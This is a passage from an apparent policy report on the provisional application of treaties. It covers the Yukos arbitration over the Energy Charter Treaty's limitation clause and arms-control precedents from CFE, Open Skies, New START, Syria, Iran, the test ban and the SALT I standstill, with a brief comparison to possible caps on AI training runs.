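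### Russia, China, the European Union and Colombia

Russian law explicitly lets the executive apply a treaty provisionally. Under Article 23 of the Federal Law on International Treaties, in the translation that Russia filed with the Dutch courts, the body that decides to sign a treaty also decides whether to apply it provisionally. For treaties in the country's name, that is usually the president. Article 15 lists disarmament and arms control treaties among those that need ratification by federal law. The executive can still apply these treaties early, but the government must submit them to the State Duma, the lower house of parliament, within six months of the start. Parliament may extend the period by passing another law.

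A Russian president can therefore lawfully do what section 303(b) prevents an American president from doing, and the six-month rule is a weak limit on that power. Russia signed the Energy Charter Treaty in December 1994 but did not send it to the Duma until August 1996, twenty months later. The arbitrators in the Yukos case treated the deadline as an internal matter that did not automatically end Russia's obligations to others, and the Dutch appeal court also gave it no effect.

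China's 1990 law on concluding treaties has no article on provisional application. Under that law, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides whether to ratify treaties of a political nature and any others whose parties have agreed to require ratification. The committee usually meets every two months and does not reject treaties that the leadership has decided to join. China could probably ratify a limit about as quickly as it could arrange to apply it early, so the missing article matters less than it would elsewhere. However, other signatories could not easily tell from published law who had authorised an early commitment, or on what terms.

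In the European Union, Article 218(5) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets the Council, where the member governments sit, authorise provisional application when it authorises signature. The Council needs the European Parliament's consent to conclude most important agreements, but not to apply them provisionally. It has usually waited for that consent anyway before applying large trade agreements, but the post-Brexit agreement had already applied for almost four months when Parliament consented.

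The EU can provisionally apply only the parts of an agreement that fall within its own powers. Many of its agreements also cover matters that belong to the member states, and for these the Council normally limits provisional application to the EU's part, according to the Commission's commentary on the Guide. Armed forces and national security remain with the member states, so one Council decision could not start an arms limit across Europe. Each government would have to check its own constitution.

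Some constitutions would prevent a government from applying an arms limit provisionally. When Colombia ratified the Vienna Convention in 1985, it entered a reservation to Article 25 because its constitution did not recognise provisional application. Article 224 of its 1991 constitution lets the president provisionally apply economic and commercial treaties agreed within international organisations that provide for it. The president must send such a treaty to Congress as soon as it starts to apply, and provisional application ends if Congress rejects it. A Colombian president could not use this exception for an arms limit.

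### The limitation clause in the Energy Charter Treaty

Article 45 of the Energy Charter Treaty combines several of these devices. Its first paragraph requires each signatory to apply the treaty from signature "to the extent that such provisional application is not inconsistent" with its constitution, statutes or regulations. The second allowed a government to declare on signing that it could not accept provisional application. That government then had to apply only the part on institutions early, and neither it nor its investors could claim the benefits of early application. The third allowed a signatory to end provisional application on sixty days' notice, but investments made in the meantime kept their protection for another twenty years.

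Russia's deputy prime minister signed the Energy Charter Treaty on 17 December 1994 without making a declaration to opt out of provisional application. When the government sent the treaty to the Duma in 1996, it wrote in the explanatory note that 12 of the 49 signatories had made such declarations and that Russia had seen no need to, because the treaty was consistent with Russian law. The Duma never ratified it. In August 2009 Russia gave notice that it would not join, and provisional application ended on 19 October 2009, after nearly fifteen years.

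By then Russia was already defending itself against a claim under the treaty. Between 2003 and 2006 the tax authorities had made enormous tax demands on the oil company Yukos and sold off its main production business, and the company had gone bankrupt. Its chief executive, Mikhail Khodorkovsky, was a political rival of President Putin. Three shareholders, two companies registered in Cyprus and one in the Isle of Man, claimed that Russia had expropriated their investment. They relied on Article 26, which lets a foreign investor take a state to international arbitration.

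Russia answered that it had never ratified the treaty, and that the limitation clause excluded Article 26 because the article was inconsistent with Russian law. If Russia was right, the arbitrators had no power to hear the case.

#### All or nothing, or piece by piece

The judgment of The Hague District Court (2016) reproduces the arbitrators' reasoning at length. The two sides disagreed about what had to be consistent with national law. Russia argued for a "piecemeal" test, which compares each article of the treaty with national law and drops those that conflict. The shareholders argued for an "all-or-nothing" test, under which the whole treaty applies if national law permits provisional application as such, whatever the individual articles contain.

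In November 2009 the arbitrators adopted the all-or-nothing reading. They relied on the word "such", which they took to refer to provisional application of "this Treaty", meaning the whole of it. They added that six states, including Austria, Italy and Turkey, had invoked the clause, each to avoid the entire treaty rather than selected articles. Their strongest argument was that if domestic law controlled the content of an international promise, a state could wait for a dispute and then announce that one of its own laws released it. They accepted that negotiators may give domestic law that role, but only in clear words.

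Nobody disputed that Russian law allows provisional application, so the whole treaty bound Russia. In case their reading was wrong, the arbitrators also checked Article 26 separately against Russian law and found no conflict.

They did accept one of Russia's arguments, that a state could invoke the limitation clause without having made any declaration or given any notice, even after what they called "years of stalwart and unqualified support" for provisional application. Other signatories could therefore first learn of a state's objection in court.

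On 18 July 2014 the arbitrators found that Russia had used its tax measures to bankrupt Yukos, acquire its assets and remove Khodorkovsky as a potential opponent. They ordered Russia to pay the three shareholders a little over $50 billion in total, split into awards of $39.97 billion, $8.20 billion and $1.85 billion.

#### The Dutch courts, 2016 to 2025

Because the arbitration had its seat in The Hague, Russia could ask the Dutch courts to set the awards aside. The Hague District Court did so on 20 April 2016, and its reading of the clause is the more natural one. "To the extent that" expresses degree, as do the German, French and Dutch versions, and negotiators who meant all-or-nothing would have written "if". The clause also mentions "regulations", and the judges could not imagine a government using a regulation to ban provisional application itself, although a regulation could easily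 conflict with one article of a treaty. The rule that a state may not use its own law as an excuse did not change their reading, because the treaty itself allows the state to rely on its law. They conceded that their reading creates uncertainty but considered it inherent in the clause.

The district court also held that Article 26 was inconsistent with Russian law if Russian law offered no basis for arbitrating this kind of dispute, even if it did not prohibit such arbitration. The court found no such basis, so it concluded that the arbitrators had lacked jurisdiction.

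The Court of Appeal in The Hague reinstated the awards on 18 February 2020. It adopted a third reading, which the shareholders had not argued before the arbitrators and now offered as a fallback. Under this reading, a signatory must apply the treaty provisionally except where its law rules out early application of certain provisions or kinds of provision. A conflict between a treaty article and an ordinary domestic rule does not create an exception. No Russian law excluded arbitration clauses from provisional application, so Article 26 bound Russia. The court added that the result would be the same on Russia's piecemeal reading, because the Russian investment laws of 1991 and 1999 expressly allowed international arbitration.

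Russia appealed again. In December 2020, the Supreme Court refused to suspend enforcement while it considered the case, according to its notice *Advocate General advises Supreme Court*. The Advocate General, who advises the court, recommended upholding the awards. He acknowledged that critics see provisional application as a potential threat to the separation of powers, according to *Setting the Stage for the Final Yukos Setting Aside Verdict* (Kluwer Arbitration Blog, 2021).

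The ruling of the Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2021), on 5 November, settled less about the clause than its outcome suggests. The judges thought the appeal court's reading looked correct but not beyond doubt, because three bodies had reached three different answers. To settle the question, they would have had to refer it to the Court of Justice of the European Union, but they did not need to because the appeal court had also found for the shareholders on Russia's own reading. They did reject the district court's additional requirement that national law contain a matching provision. "Not inconsistent" means only that the treaty and national law must not conflict. Otherwise early application would have almost no practical effect, since governments often make treaties to create arrangements that their own laws lack.

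The Supreme Court nevertheless quashed the judgment on a different point. The appeal court had refused on procedural grounds to consider Russia's claim that the shareholders had committed fraud in the arbitration. The Supreme Court sent only that question to the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, which rejected the claim in February 2024. On 17 October 2025 the Supreme Court dismissed Russia's last appeal, agreeing that Russia had raised the fraud argument too late (Wilts, *Dutch Supreme Court maintains Yukos awards in final ruling*, 2025). With interest, Russia now owes more than $65 billion, according to *Final verdict in the 'Yukos case'* (2025), an analysis by the Warsaw research institute OSW. The shareholders' lawyers, Loyens & Loeff, report that the Dutch courts have also allowed their clients to recover the money from Russian state vodka trademarks, including Stolichnaya.

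### The three readings applied to an arms limit

Suppose a treaty with the same limitation clause as the Energy Charter Treaty caps missile launchers in one article and, in another, gives foreign inspectors access to private factories without a warrant. One signatory's constitution allows provisional application in general. But one of that country's statutes forbids officials to enter a private factory without a warrant, and another bars any arms limit from taking effect until the legislature approves it.

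| Reading | What decides the matter | Does the cap apply early? | Do the inspections apply early? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing (arbitrators, 2009) | Whether national law forbids provisional application as such | Yes | Yes |
| Piecemeal (district court, 2016) | Whether the article conflicts with any domestic rule | No | No |
| By category (appeal court, 2020) | Whether national law bars early application of that kind of provision | No | Yes |

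The second statute is a simplified version of section 303(b). Under the piecemeal and category readings, the United States could sign this treaty and still exceed the cap until Congress acted. The treaty's clause would bind Russia to the cap under all three readings, because Russian law allows early application even of arms control treaties. Under the all-or-nothing reading, it would also bind the United States, even though a statute forbade the president to make that commitment. The other signatories might not learn whether the United States was bound until someone exceeded the cap.

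The uncertainty in the Yukos case was eventually resolved because private companies with billions at stake could take the question to arbitration. Arms limits create no such claimants, and many arms treaties have no court to settle disputes. Resolving the question also took twenty years from the start of arbitration in 2005, so an interim limit lasting a year or two would expire before anyone had an answer.

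### What a drafter can do instead

The simplest response is to have no limitation clause and accept that some governments will not sign. Rewording the clause helps less than one might expect. A 2009 agreement on the joint rapid-reaction forces of the Collective Security Treaty Organization, the military alliance led by Russia, applies from signature "unless it contravenes the national laws of the Parties". "Unless" suggests all-or-nothing application more clearly than "to the extent that", but leaves unclear whether one conflicting article is enough to stop the whole agreement from applying. The West African energy protocol of 2003 copied the Energy Charter clause almost word for word, including its ambiguity.

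Before the Energy Charter negotiators added the word "regulations", the chairman of the legal advisory committee warned that it would let "relatively minor impediments in the form of regulations" stop a government from applying the treaty, even though the government could easily change them.

A safer method is to make each government disclose its legal obstacles when it signs. The following clause could go into a treaty that sets its limits in Articles 2 to 4:

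> On signing, each state shall give the others a list of any articles that its law prevents it from applying provisionally, and identify the rule that prevents it. It shall provisionally apply every article it has not listed, and may not later rely on its own law to refuse. It may remove an article from its list at any time. A state need not apply Articles 2 to 4 provisionally while any signatory still lists any of them.

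Under this clause, the list determines what applies, so nobody has to argue over the meaning of "inconsistent". The clause also fixes the date at which national law is assessed, so a government cannot pass a conflicting statute afterwards and claim to be free of its obligations. The Yukos arbitrators held that the law in force at signature was decisive, but the treaty did not say so. Requiring a government to name the rule it relies on lets other governments check the claim and discourages vague appeals to a constitution.

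The last sentence adds the reciprocity that the Energy Charter Treaty lacked. Under that treaty, a state that openly opted out lost the benefits of early application, but a state that stayed silent and invoked the limitation clause years later did not clearly lose anything. That may be tolerable for trade and investment, but not for a ceiling, because a government would be holding back its own forces while a rival whose national law excused it kept building. The drawback is that one state's list can delay the limits for everyone.

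Under the clause, an American president could sign the treaty, apply the data exchange at once, and list the ceilings as exempt from provisional application because of section 303(b). The president could then ask Congress for a joint resolution and remove the ceilings from the list when it passed. The limits would start well before the Senate finished considering the treaty.

The clause has two drawbacks. Government lawyers would need time to review their law before signing, which an urgent negotiation may not allow, and some governments would protect themselves by listing too much. A president could also defy the statute by leaving the ceilings off the list. Under the Commission's guidelines, his promise would still bind the country unless the violation was manifest and concerned a rule of fundamental importance. The United States could argue that the violation was manifest because the statute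 has been published and in force since 1961, but other governments could answer that American lawyers disagree about how far it reaches.

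## Arms control treaties applied before they entered into force

Section 303(b) gives an American president reason to apply a treaty's data exchange early and leave the ceilings for later. Negotiators have often divided arms treaties this way even where no statute required it. States have generally applied data exchange and institutions early, but usually not inspections. They have seldom applied numerical limits early, though there are a few examples.

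### Conventional forces in Europe

Twenty-two members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) on 19 November 1990. It limited how many tanks, armoured vehicles, artillery pieces, combat aircraft and attack helicopters they could keep between the Atlantic and the Urals.

The *Protocol on the Provisional Application of Certain Provisions* (1990) took effect on signature and ran for 12 months unless all the parties agreed to extend it. It covered the exchange of information on forces, preliminary steps such as naming inspectors, and the Joint Consultative Group, a standing committee of the parties. It left out the articles that set the ceilings and the one that gave states the right to inspect. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol* explains that, before entry into force, the committee was to deal mainly with administration and with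 any problems in the provisions already being applied.

A single state could end the protocol for everybody by announcing that it would not join the treaty, whereas under Article 25 such a notice releases only the state that sends it. The protocol's rule suited a treaty that balanced two blocs, since neither side would have wanted to stay bound after a major opponent had left.

Even this limited early application helped settle a dispute over Soviet equipment. Before signing, Moscow had moved large quantities of equipment east of the Urals, outside the treaty's area, and it then claimed that some ground units it had transferred to the navy did not count. Western governments could challenge the Soviet figures because the parties had already exchanged data, and both sides could work out their differences in the committee. In June 1991 the Soviet representative told the committee that his government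 would make up for the naval units and scrap part of the equipment it had moved east. President Bush sent the treaty to the Senate only after that.

#### All provisions from 17 July 1992

The Soviet Union broke up before the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe entered into force, and its successor states in the treaty area had to divide its allowances among themselves and ratify the treaty. On 5 June 1992 the parties resolved to have the treaty in force by a summit in Helsinki on 9 and 10 July. Some parliaments had not finished by then, so 29 states signed a one-page agreement at the summit, the *Provisional Application of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1992). It applied every provision of the treaty from 17 July for 120 days, or until entry into force if that came sooner. The parties described this as "an improvement to the Treaty", probably to prevent it from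 being called an amendment, which would itself have needed ratification.

The treaty entered into force on 9 November, according to the encyclopedia entry *CFE Treaty*, five days before the 120 days ran out. The agreement had no exit clause, so any state could have left by giving notice under the default rule, but none did.

The Helsinki agreement provisionally applied "all of the provisions" of the treaty, including the ceilings, but it is not a clear counterexample to the hypothesis. The treaty gave states 40 months to get down to the ceilings, so nobody had to be below any of them during the 115 days of provisional application. The agreement counted every deadline, including the 40 months, from 17 July, even after the treaty had entered into force, so the ceilings became binding in November 1995 instead of March 1996.

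The treaty's most intensive round of inspections, in which states checked one another's declared holdings on the ground during the first 120 days, began in July. Zellner and Dunay, in *When the Past Meets the Future*, report that 58,000 weapons systems were eliminated and about 3,000 on-site inspections carried out in the treaty's first years. Most of this happened after the treaty entered into force in November 1992, but provisional application allowed both the eliminations and the inspections to begin nearly four months earlier.

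The American president had full authority to sign the Helsinki agreement because the Senate had approved the treaty in November 1991. For the United States, early application covered only the time until other countries ratified.

#### Limits that took effect at once

Three declarations accompanied the treaty in 1990, and only the freeze on troop levels applied immediately. All the parties made a political commitment not to increase the authorised peacetime strength of their forces in the area while they negotiated a follow-on agreement on troop numbers. Germany promised to cut its armed forces to 370,000, but the cuts would begin only when the treaty entered into force. The parties also agreed to keep no more than 400 land-based naval combat aircraft each, starting 40 months after entry into force.

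In 1996 the parties went further and provisionally applied a legally binding numerical limit. The treaty restricted how much equipment Russia could keep near its northern and southern borders, and Russia, then at war in Chechnya, had exceeded the limits. On 31 May the parties agreed to shrink the restricted zone and give Russia three more years to comply. A clause in the agreement, which the International Law Commission includes in its collected examples, put selected parts into effect the same day, until 15 December, while governments completed their approvals. The parties later extended this period, and the agreement entered into force in May 1997.

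The paragraphs that applied early capped Russian equipment in the old zone at roughly 1,900 tanks, 4,400 armoured vehicles and 2,400 artillery pieces, and set a smaller cap for Ukraine in the Odessa region. The Russian caps were close to what Russia already had there, so it did not have to scrap anything to comply. None of the caps limited American forces, so the president could accept them without conflicting with section 303(b).

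### Open Skies

The Treaty on Open Skies, signed in Helsinki on 24 March 1992, lets its parties fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. Under Article XVIII (Government of Canada, *Treaty On Open Skies*, 2002), the signatories applied only supporting provisions from signature, not the right to fly. These provisions covered the consultative commission, how to send notifications, the lists of people who would take part in flights, and the treatment of Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg as one party.

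The American government's article-by-article analysis explains the choices under *Article XIII*. The commission needed valid rules for taking decisions so that it could begin work at once, and it first met on 2 April 1992, nine days after signature. Each state had to send the others a standing diplomatic clearance number for flights by 22 June so that planning could start. The signatories left the commission's explicit power to consider compliance questions out of provisional application. They also left out the provisions on visas and diplomatic immunity for flight crews, without which few governments would have sent officers over a former enemy's bases.

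This early application lasted 12 months and could continue only if all the signatories agreed. According to the analysis, they could not revive it once it had lapsed. The Government of Canada's *Treaty on Open Skies*, a list of dates kept by one of the treaty's depositaries, gives 22 October 1993 for provisional application. Provisional application must have begun earlier, since the commission was already meeting in 1992, so this may be the date of a renewal.

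The Open Skies Treaty did not enter into force until 1 January 2002. By mid-1995, 22 states had ratified it, but it also needed ratification by every state with a large quota of flights, including Russia, Belarus and Ukraine. *Open Skies* (Dunay, Krasznai et al., 2004) attributes the delay mainly to Russia, where officers remembered American spy flights and President Yeltsin was in a long deadlock with the Duma. The Duma received the treaty in September 1994 and approved it only in April 2001. Ukraine's parliament failed to approve it in 1996 and 1998, then did so in 2000.

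Governments carried out nearly 400 test flights before the Open Skies Treaty entered into force, with 18 states providing aircraft, and Dunay and colleagues judge the results close to those of full implementation. Pairs or groups of states arranged these flights voluntarily, so a government could refuse one without breaking any rule. Russia took part more often after 1997, and an analytical note prepared for the Duma argued that the treaty would help Russia make up for the West's advantage in gathering information. The test flights may therefore have helped bring about Russia's ratification, although Yeltsin's departure probably mattered more.

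The commission used the decade to work out how to certify cameras and aircraft, which the treaty had left partly open. Certification could not begin until the treaty was in force. Boese reported in *Open Skies Treaty Enters Into Force* that inspectors would check the aircraft between April and July 2002, and the first flights under the treaty took place that August. Early application let governments prepare for the flights, but no government had a right to one for more than ten years after signature.

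### Part Eight of the New START Protocol

New START, which expired in February 2026, had a protocol whose Part Eight "governs provisional application of certain provisions" of the treaty and the protocol, according to an outline published by the U.S. Department of Defense. The exchange of facility lists and site diagrams in May 2010 must have been made under Part Eight. Either government could have ended provisional application by giving notice under Article 25 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties.

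New START's ceilings were not due until 2018, so they could not have applied before the treaty entered into force. Inspections also had to wait for entry into force, and according to the State Department's analysis of the treaty, *New START ABA*, so did the deadlines for preparing for them. Each side had five days after that date to name the types of aircraft its inspectors would use, and the United States had 120 days to show Russia that the nuclear bombers it had sealed and stored in Arizona carried no nuclear weapons.

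The delay left a gap in inspections. They had ended when the previous treaty, START I, expired in December 2009, and American and Russian inspectors did not return to each other's missile bases until April 2011, sixteen months later. The site diagrams exchanged in 2010 showed each government where it would eventually be able to inspect, but neither could use them to check whether the other side's declarations were true.

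### Syria and the Chemical Weapons Convention

Syria acted in much greater haste. In August 2013 a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in the suburbs of Damascus, and the United States threatened air strikes. On 14 September Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans these weapons completely, and declared that it would apply the convention provisionally for the 30 days before it entered into force for Syria. The same day, the United States and Russia agreed in Geneva on a plan to destroy Syria's arsenal by mid-2014.

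Syria's declaration alone probably did not meet the Commission's requirement of express acceptance, but two decisions on 27 September made this matter much less. The executive council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, the body that administers the convention, set a destruction timetable for Syria and treated the convention as already applying to it. Hours later the UN Security Council obliged Syria to comply with that timetable, so withdrawing its declaration would not have freed Syria from its obligations.

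Inspectors arrived in Damascus on 1 October 2013, and Syrian personnel began destroying equipment under their supervision on 6 October, eight days before the Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force for Syria. By the end of the month they had made the declared production and filling equipment unusable. Ships carried the last of about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals out of the country in June 2014.

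Syria gave up more than any other state has under a provisionally applied arms treaty, and it did so under threat of attack and with its ally Russia supporting the plan. The arrangement also depended on Syria's declaration being accurate. Inspectors later found gaps in the declaration, and international investigators attributed further chemical attacks to Syrian government forces, including one with sarin in 2017.

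### Iran's Additional Protocol

An Additional Protocol supplements the International Atomic Energy Agency's ordinary inspections of a state's declared nuclear material. The state must also report activities that involve no nuclear material, such as making parts for centrifuges that enrich uranium. Inspectors may visit places the state has not declared as nuclear sites, usually on 24 hours' notice. Under the agency's model text, a state may declare at any time before entry into force that it will apply the protocol provisionally. Iran has never ratified its protocol, but it has applied it early twice and stopped both times.

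#### 2003 to 2006

Iran signed the Additional Protocol in December 2003, after the International Atomic Energy Agency had uncovered years of undeclared nuclear work. In an understanding with Britain, France and Germany, it promised to act in accordance with the protocol until it ratified. On 4 February 2006 the agency's board voted to report Iran to the Security Council. Two days later Iran wrote to the agency that it was immediately ending its compliance, which it described as voluntary and not legally binding.

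The agency kept its right to inspect declared sites such as the enrichment plant at Natanz, but it lost short-notice visits to other places and Iran's wider declarations. This made it much harder to find out how many centrifuges Iran was building or whether it had undeclared facilities. In its reports over the following years, the agency repeatedly said that it could not give credible assurance that Iran had no undeclared nuclear material.

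#### 2016 to 2021

Iran resumed applying the protocol on 16 January 2016 under the 2015 nuclear deal, which had replaced an interim deal from 2013. Iran was to seek ratification of the protocol by 2023. The United States left the deal in 2018 and reimposed sanctions. In December 2020 the Iranian parliament passed a law requiring the government to stop applying the protocol unless the sanctions were eased, and the government stopped on 23 February 2021.

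This time Iran relied on what it considered the other side's failure to keep the deal, without announcing that it would never join the protocol. The Commission's Guide, adopted later that year, leaves this kind of ground open to a state.

The inspectors again lost short-notice access and the wider declarations, along with extra measures under the deal, such as daily access to the enrichment plants. A temporary understanding kept the agency's cameras running in centrifuge workshops, but Iran held the recordings and did not hand them over. In June 2022 Iran had the cameras removed. The agency has since reported that it lost track of how many centrifuges and key components Iran had made and could not restore this knowledge.

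If a state abandons a limit on missiles and later returns to it, the other side can count its missiles again. But inspectors who return after a break in monitoring cannot see what happened while they were away. If a state can end provisional monitoring overnight, it can leave a permanent gap in the record. A notice period would at least give inspectors time to take a final inventory.

### The nuclear test ban's monitoring network

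The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is not in force and its signatories do not apply it provisionally, but most of its monitoring system is operating. In November 1996 the signatories created a preparatory commission by resolution, with a budget and a staff in Vienna. The treaty requires its verification system to be ready when it enters into force, so the commission had a reason to build the system beforehand and operate it provisionally.

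The treaty lists 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories. The stations monitor the ground, the oceans and the atmosphere for shock waves, and sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. By 2024 the commission had certified a little over 300 of the 337 facilities. The network detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017.

The United States hosts monitoring stations for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty and pays the largest share of the budget, even though its Senate rejected the treaty in 1999. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023 but said it would keep its stations running. Monitoring continued after both decisions because it is based on a separate resolution and on arrangements with each host country.

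That basis is weak when a host country has something to hide. In August 2019 an explosion at a Russian naval test site killed several people and released radiation. Several Russian monitoring stations soon stopped sending data, and the Russian government said that sending it was voluntary. The signatories have built a system for detecting tests, but until the treaty enters into force, the ban is not in effect and the commission cannot use the treaty's strongest tool, inspecting the site of a suspected explosion.

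### Prohibitions that states can apply alone

Three treaties on conventional weapons let each government decide for itself whether to apply some provisions early, because these treaties rest on the view that the weapons or sales are wrong whatever other states do. The 1997 landmine convention lets a state declare, when it ratifies, that it will provisionally apply the central ban on using, making, stockpiling and transferring anti-personnel mines. The declaration doesn't cover the requirement to destroy existing mines. Examples collected by the International Law Commission include a similar clause in the 2008 cluster munitions convention, covering that treaty's general prohibitions. In both cases the state has already ratified, so early application covers only the months before the treaty enters into force for it. The 2013 Arms Trade Treaty goes further, because a state can declare on signing,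 before its parliament has approved the treaty, that it will apply the two articles on arms exports. None of the clauses extends to the articles on reporting or institutions.

### What states apply early

| Case | Applied early | Left until later | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFE, from November 1990 | Data exchange, committee, preparations for inspections | Ceilings and inspections | Any one state, for everyone |
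| CFE, July to November 1992 | Everything, including inspections | Nothing, but the ceilings were not yet due | Any state, for itself |
| CFE border zones, 1996 to 1997 | Caps on Russian and Ukrainian equipment | Lower limits, due in 1999 | Any state, for itself |
| Open Skies, from 1992 | Commission, notifications, personnel lists | Observation flights | Any signatory, by refusing a renewal |
| New START, 2010 to 2011 | Lists of facilities and site diagrams | Ceilings and inspections | Either government |
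| Syria, 2013 | The whole convention, including destruction | Nothing | Syria, until the Security Council acted |
| Iran, 2003 to 2006 and 2016 to 2021 | Wider declarations and short-notice access | Nothing | Iran |
| Test ban, since 1996 | Monitoring stations and data centre | The ban and on-site inspections | Each host, for its own stations |
| Landmines, cluster munitions, arms trade | Core prohibitions | Reporting and institutions | Each declaring state, for itself |

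The hypothesis holds for data exchange and institutions in treaties where each side's restraint depends on the other's. Governments lose little by sending a list or attending a committee, and they can stop without having given up any weapons. The hypothesis does not fit the three treaties on conventional weapons, where governments apply the prohibitions first.

Provisional application has mostly excluded inspections. The first CFE protocol, Open Skies and New START all left them out, and so does the test-ban commission's work. Inspectors need visas, immunity and a legal right to enter, and governments are reluctant to open military sites to a state that may never ratify. Inspections before entry into force took place when most parties had already ratified, as with CFE in July 1992, or when inspections were the whole purpose of the agreement, as in Iran. In Syria, inspectors came to supervise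 destruction that the Security Council had ordered.

Numerical limits seldom start early, but this is weaker evidence of reluctance than it seems. The CFE and New START ceilings required reductions that took years, so provisional application could at most bring the deadline forward, as it did for CFE in 1992. When a limit only required states to stay near their existing levels, governments did apply it early, by declaration in 1990 and by binding agreement in 1996.

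A cap on future AI training runs would be more like those standstills than like New START, because a government could comply without destroying anything. The precedents are modest, though, because the 1990 declaration was not binding, and the binding caps of 1996 held two states to levels chosen to fit what Russia already had. Those caps were also added to a treaty whose inspectors had been at work for almost four years.

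## The SALT I Interim Agreement of 1972

On 26 May 1972 President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow. The ABM Treaty, which had no end date, restricted each country's defences against ballistic missiles. The Interim Agreement was to last five years and stopped both countries from building more launchers for long-range missiles while they negotiated a fuller treaty.

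The negotiators nearly left out offensive weapons. The Soviet Union wanted to limit only missile defences, while the United States insisted on at least a start on limiting offensive forces. The deadlock lasted until 20 May 1971, when the two governments announced a compromise under which they would conclude a treaty on defences and partially limit some offensive systems, according to *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks Treaty (SALT I)*, a summary by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington non-profit.

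### What the two sides froze

Under Article I of the *Interim Agreement* (1972), neither side could start building fixed launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) after 1 July 1972, but each could finish the launchers it was already building on the day of signature. The agreement gives no number of ICBM launchers for either country. In a report to Nixon dated 10 June, the Department of State (1972) counted 1,054 American launchers and estimated that the Soviet Union had about 1,618, including those under construction. The Soviet ceiling was therefore an American estimate that the Soviet Union did not have to confirm.

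Article II prohibited converting launchers for light or older missiles into launchers for modern heavy ones. The ban was aimed at the SS-9, the largest Soviet missile, whose very large payload worried American planners. The Soviet Union had 313 launchers for modern heavy missiles, finished or under construction, and the United States had none.

Article III and the Protocol limited missiles on submarines. Each side could go above its baseline, up to a higher ceiling, only by scrapping one old launcher for every new one.

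| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers in May 1972 | 1,054 | about 1,618 |
| Submarine launchers, baseline | 656 | 740 |
| Submarine launchers, ceiling | 710 | 950 |
| Modern missile submarines, ceiling | 44 | 62 |
| Old launchers to scrap in order to reach the ceiling | 54 | 210 |
| All launchers, before or after the exchange | 1,710 | about 2,358 |

If the Soviet Union, already at 740 submarine launchers, finished a submarine with 16 more, it would have to start dismantling 16 older launchers by the day the new submarine began its sea trials. The Soviet total would stay at about 2,358, but 16 obsolete missiles would be replaced by 16 modern ones that were much harder to find.

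Article IV allowed both sides to modernise and replace their missiles and launchers within these limits. The parties agreed not to increase the dimensions of their missile silos "significantly", which they took to mean by more than 10 to 15 percent. They did not say whether that applied to the width, the depth or both. A silo 15 percent wider has 32 percent more volume, and one also 15 percent deeper has 52 percent more. SALT II, the treaty meant to replace the Interim Agreement, settled the point by limiting the increase in volume to 32 percent.

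### Checking, leaving and continuing to negotiate

Each government used national technical means, its own satellites and other remote sensors, to check the other's compliance. Article V prohibited interference with these means and deliberate concealment that impeded them, but it did not require either side to change its current construction practices. The American delegation stated for the record that it was particularly concerned with how these rules applied to submarine fitting-out yards, since a roof over a dock would hide the work.

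The agreement provided for no on-site inspections, which helps explain why the negotiators chose to limit launchers. Satellites could photograph a silo throughout the many months it took to build, but the photographs could not show how many warheads were inside a missile's nose cone.

The Interim Agreement had no penalties for non-compliance, but Article VI let the parties use the Standing Consultative Commission, a joint body created by the ABM Treaty, and they took their complaints there. NTI's summary is therefore only partly right that no mechanism existed to deal with non-compliance. In 1976 the Soviet Union fell behind in dismantling 41 old launchers that it had to scrap in exchange for new submarine launchers. It admitted the delay, promised to finish by June and to begin no more sea trials until then, and kept the promise. The Soviet side complained about shelters that American crews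 had put over missile silos during conversion work. The commission could handle such disputes because both governments still wanted the agreement.

A party could withdraw on six months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests, and it had to describe those events in the notice. Neither government ever gave notice. A state that applies a treaty provisionally can often leave as soon as its notice arrives, whereas the Interim Agreement would have given the other side half a year to respond. That is short compared with the years it takes to build a missile submarine, but far better than no warning.

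In Article VII the parties undertook to continue "active negotiations" and agreed that the interim limits would not prejudice the terms of a later treaty. To add pressure, Gerard Smith, the chief US negotiator, told the Soviet delegation on 9 May 1972 that failure to achieve a more complete agreement on offensive arms within five years could be grounds for leaving the ABM Treaty. The parties did not reach such an agreement in that time, but the United States stayed in the ABM Treaty until 2002.

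### The standstill from May to October

The Interim Agreement could not enter into force until both sides had accepted it and ratified the ABM Treaty. The United States had no new missile launchers under construction, while the Soviet Union was building both silos and submarines, so Washington had more reason to worry about the wait.

On 6 May 1972 Vladimir Semenov, who led the Soviet delegation, proposed "to accommodate the wishes of the U.S. side" by having both countries in fact observe the obligations of the two agreements from the date of signature. The American delegation accepted in principle on 20 May and stated its understanding that, until ratification and acceptance, neither side would take any action that the agreements would prohibit once in force. This would continue unless one side gave notice that it did not intend to proceed. The Soviet delegation agreed.

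The standstill lasted 130 days, from 26 May to 3 October, when the two governments exchanged their notices and the Interim Agreement entered into force. Neither side gave notice to end the standstill.

This understanding worked much like provisional application under Article 25 of the Vienna Convention, which was not yet in force. The two sides had agreed "in some other manner" to observe the limits early, and either could end the arrangement by announcing that it would not go through with the agreements. But the American wording covered only actions that the agreements would prohibit, so it did not clearly extend to duties to act, such as scrapping old launchers.

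It is less clear whether the standstill was legally binding. The delegations recorded it as a "common understanding", and the State Department wrote only that the signatories "understand" what they would refrain from doing. A firmer promise would have caused trouble in Washington because Congress had not yet voted, though Nixon could have ordered everything the standstill required of the United States himself. The standstill mainly affected missile defences, because the United States had started building a second site, in Montana, that the ABM Treaty would not allow it to finish.

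The dates in the text also left a small gap. Article I prohibited new starts only after 1 July, five weeks after signature. Read literally, the agreement did not prohibit a state from starting a silo on 10 June. But states could finish only launchers that were under active construction on 26 May, so this one might have had to leave its new silo half built. The State Department treated 26 May as the date that mattered. Negotiators who want a freeze to begin at signature can avoid this problem by using a single date throughout.

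### Why both houses of Congress voted

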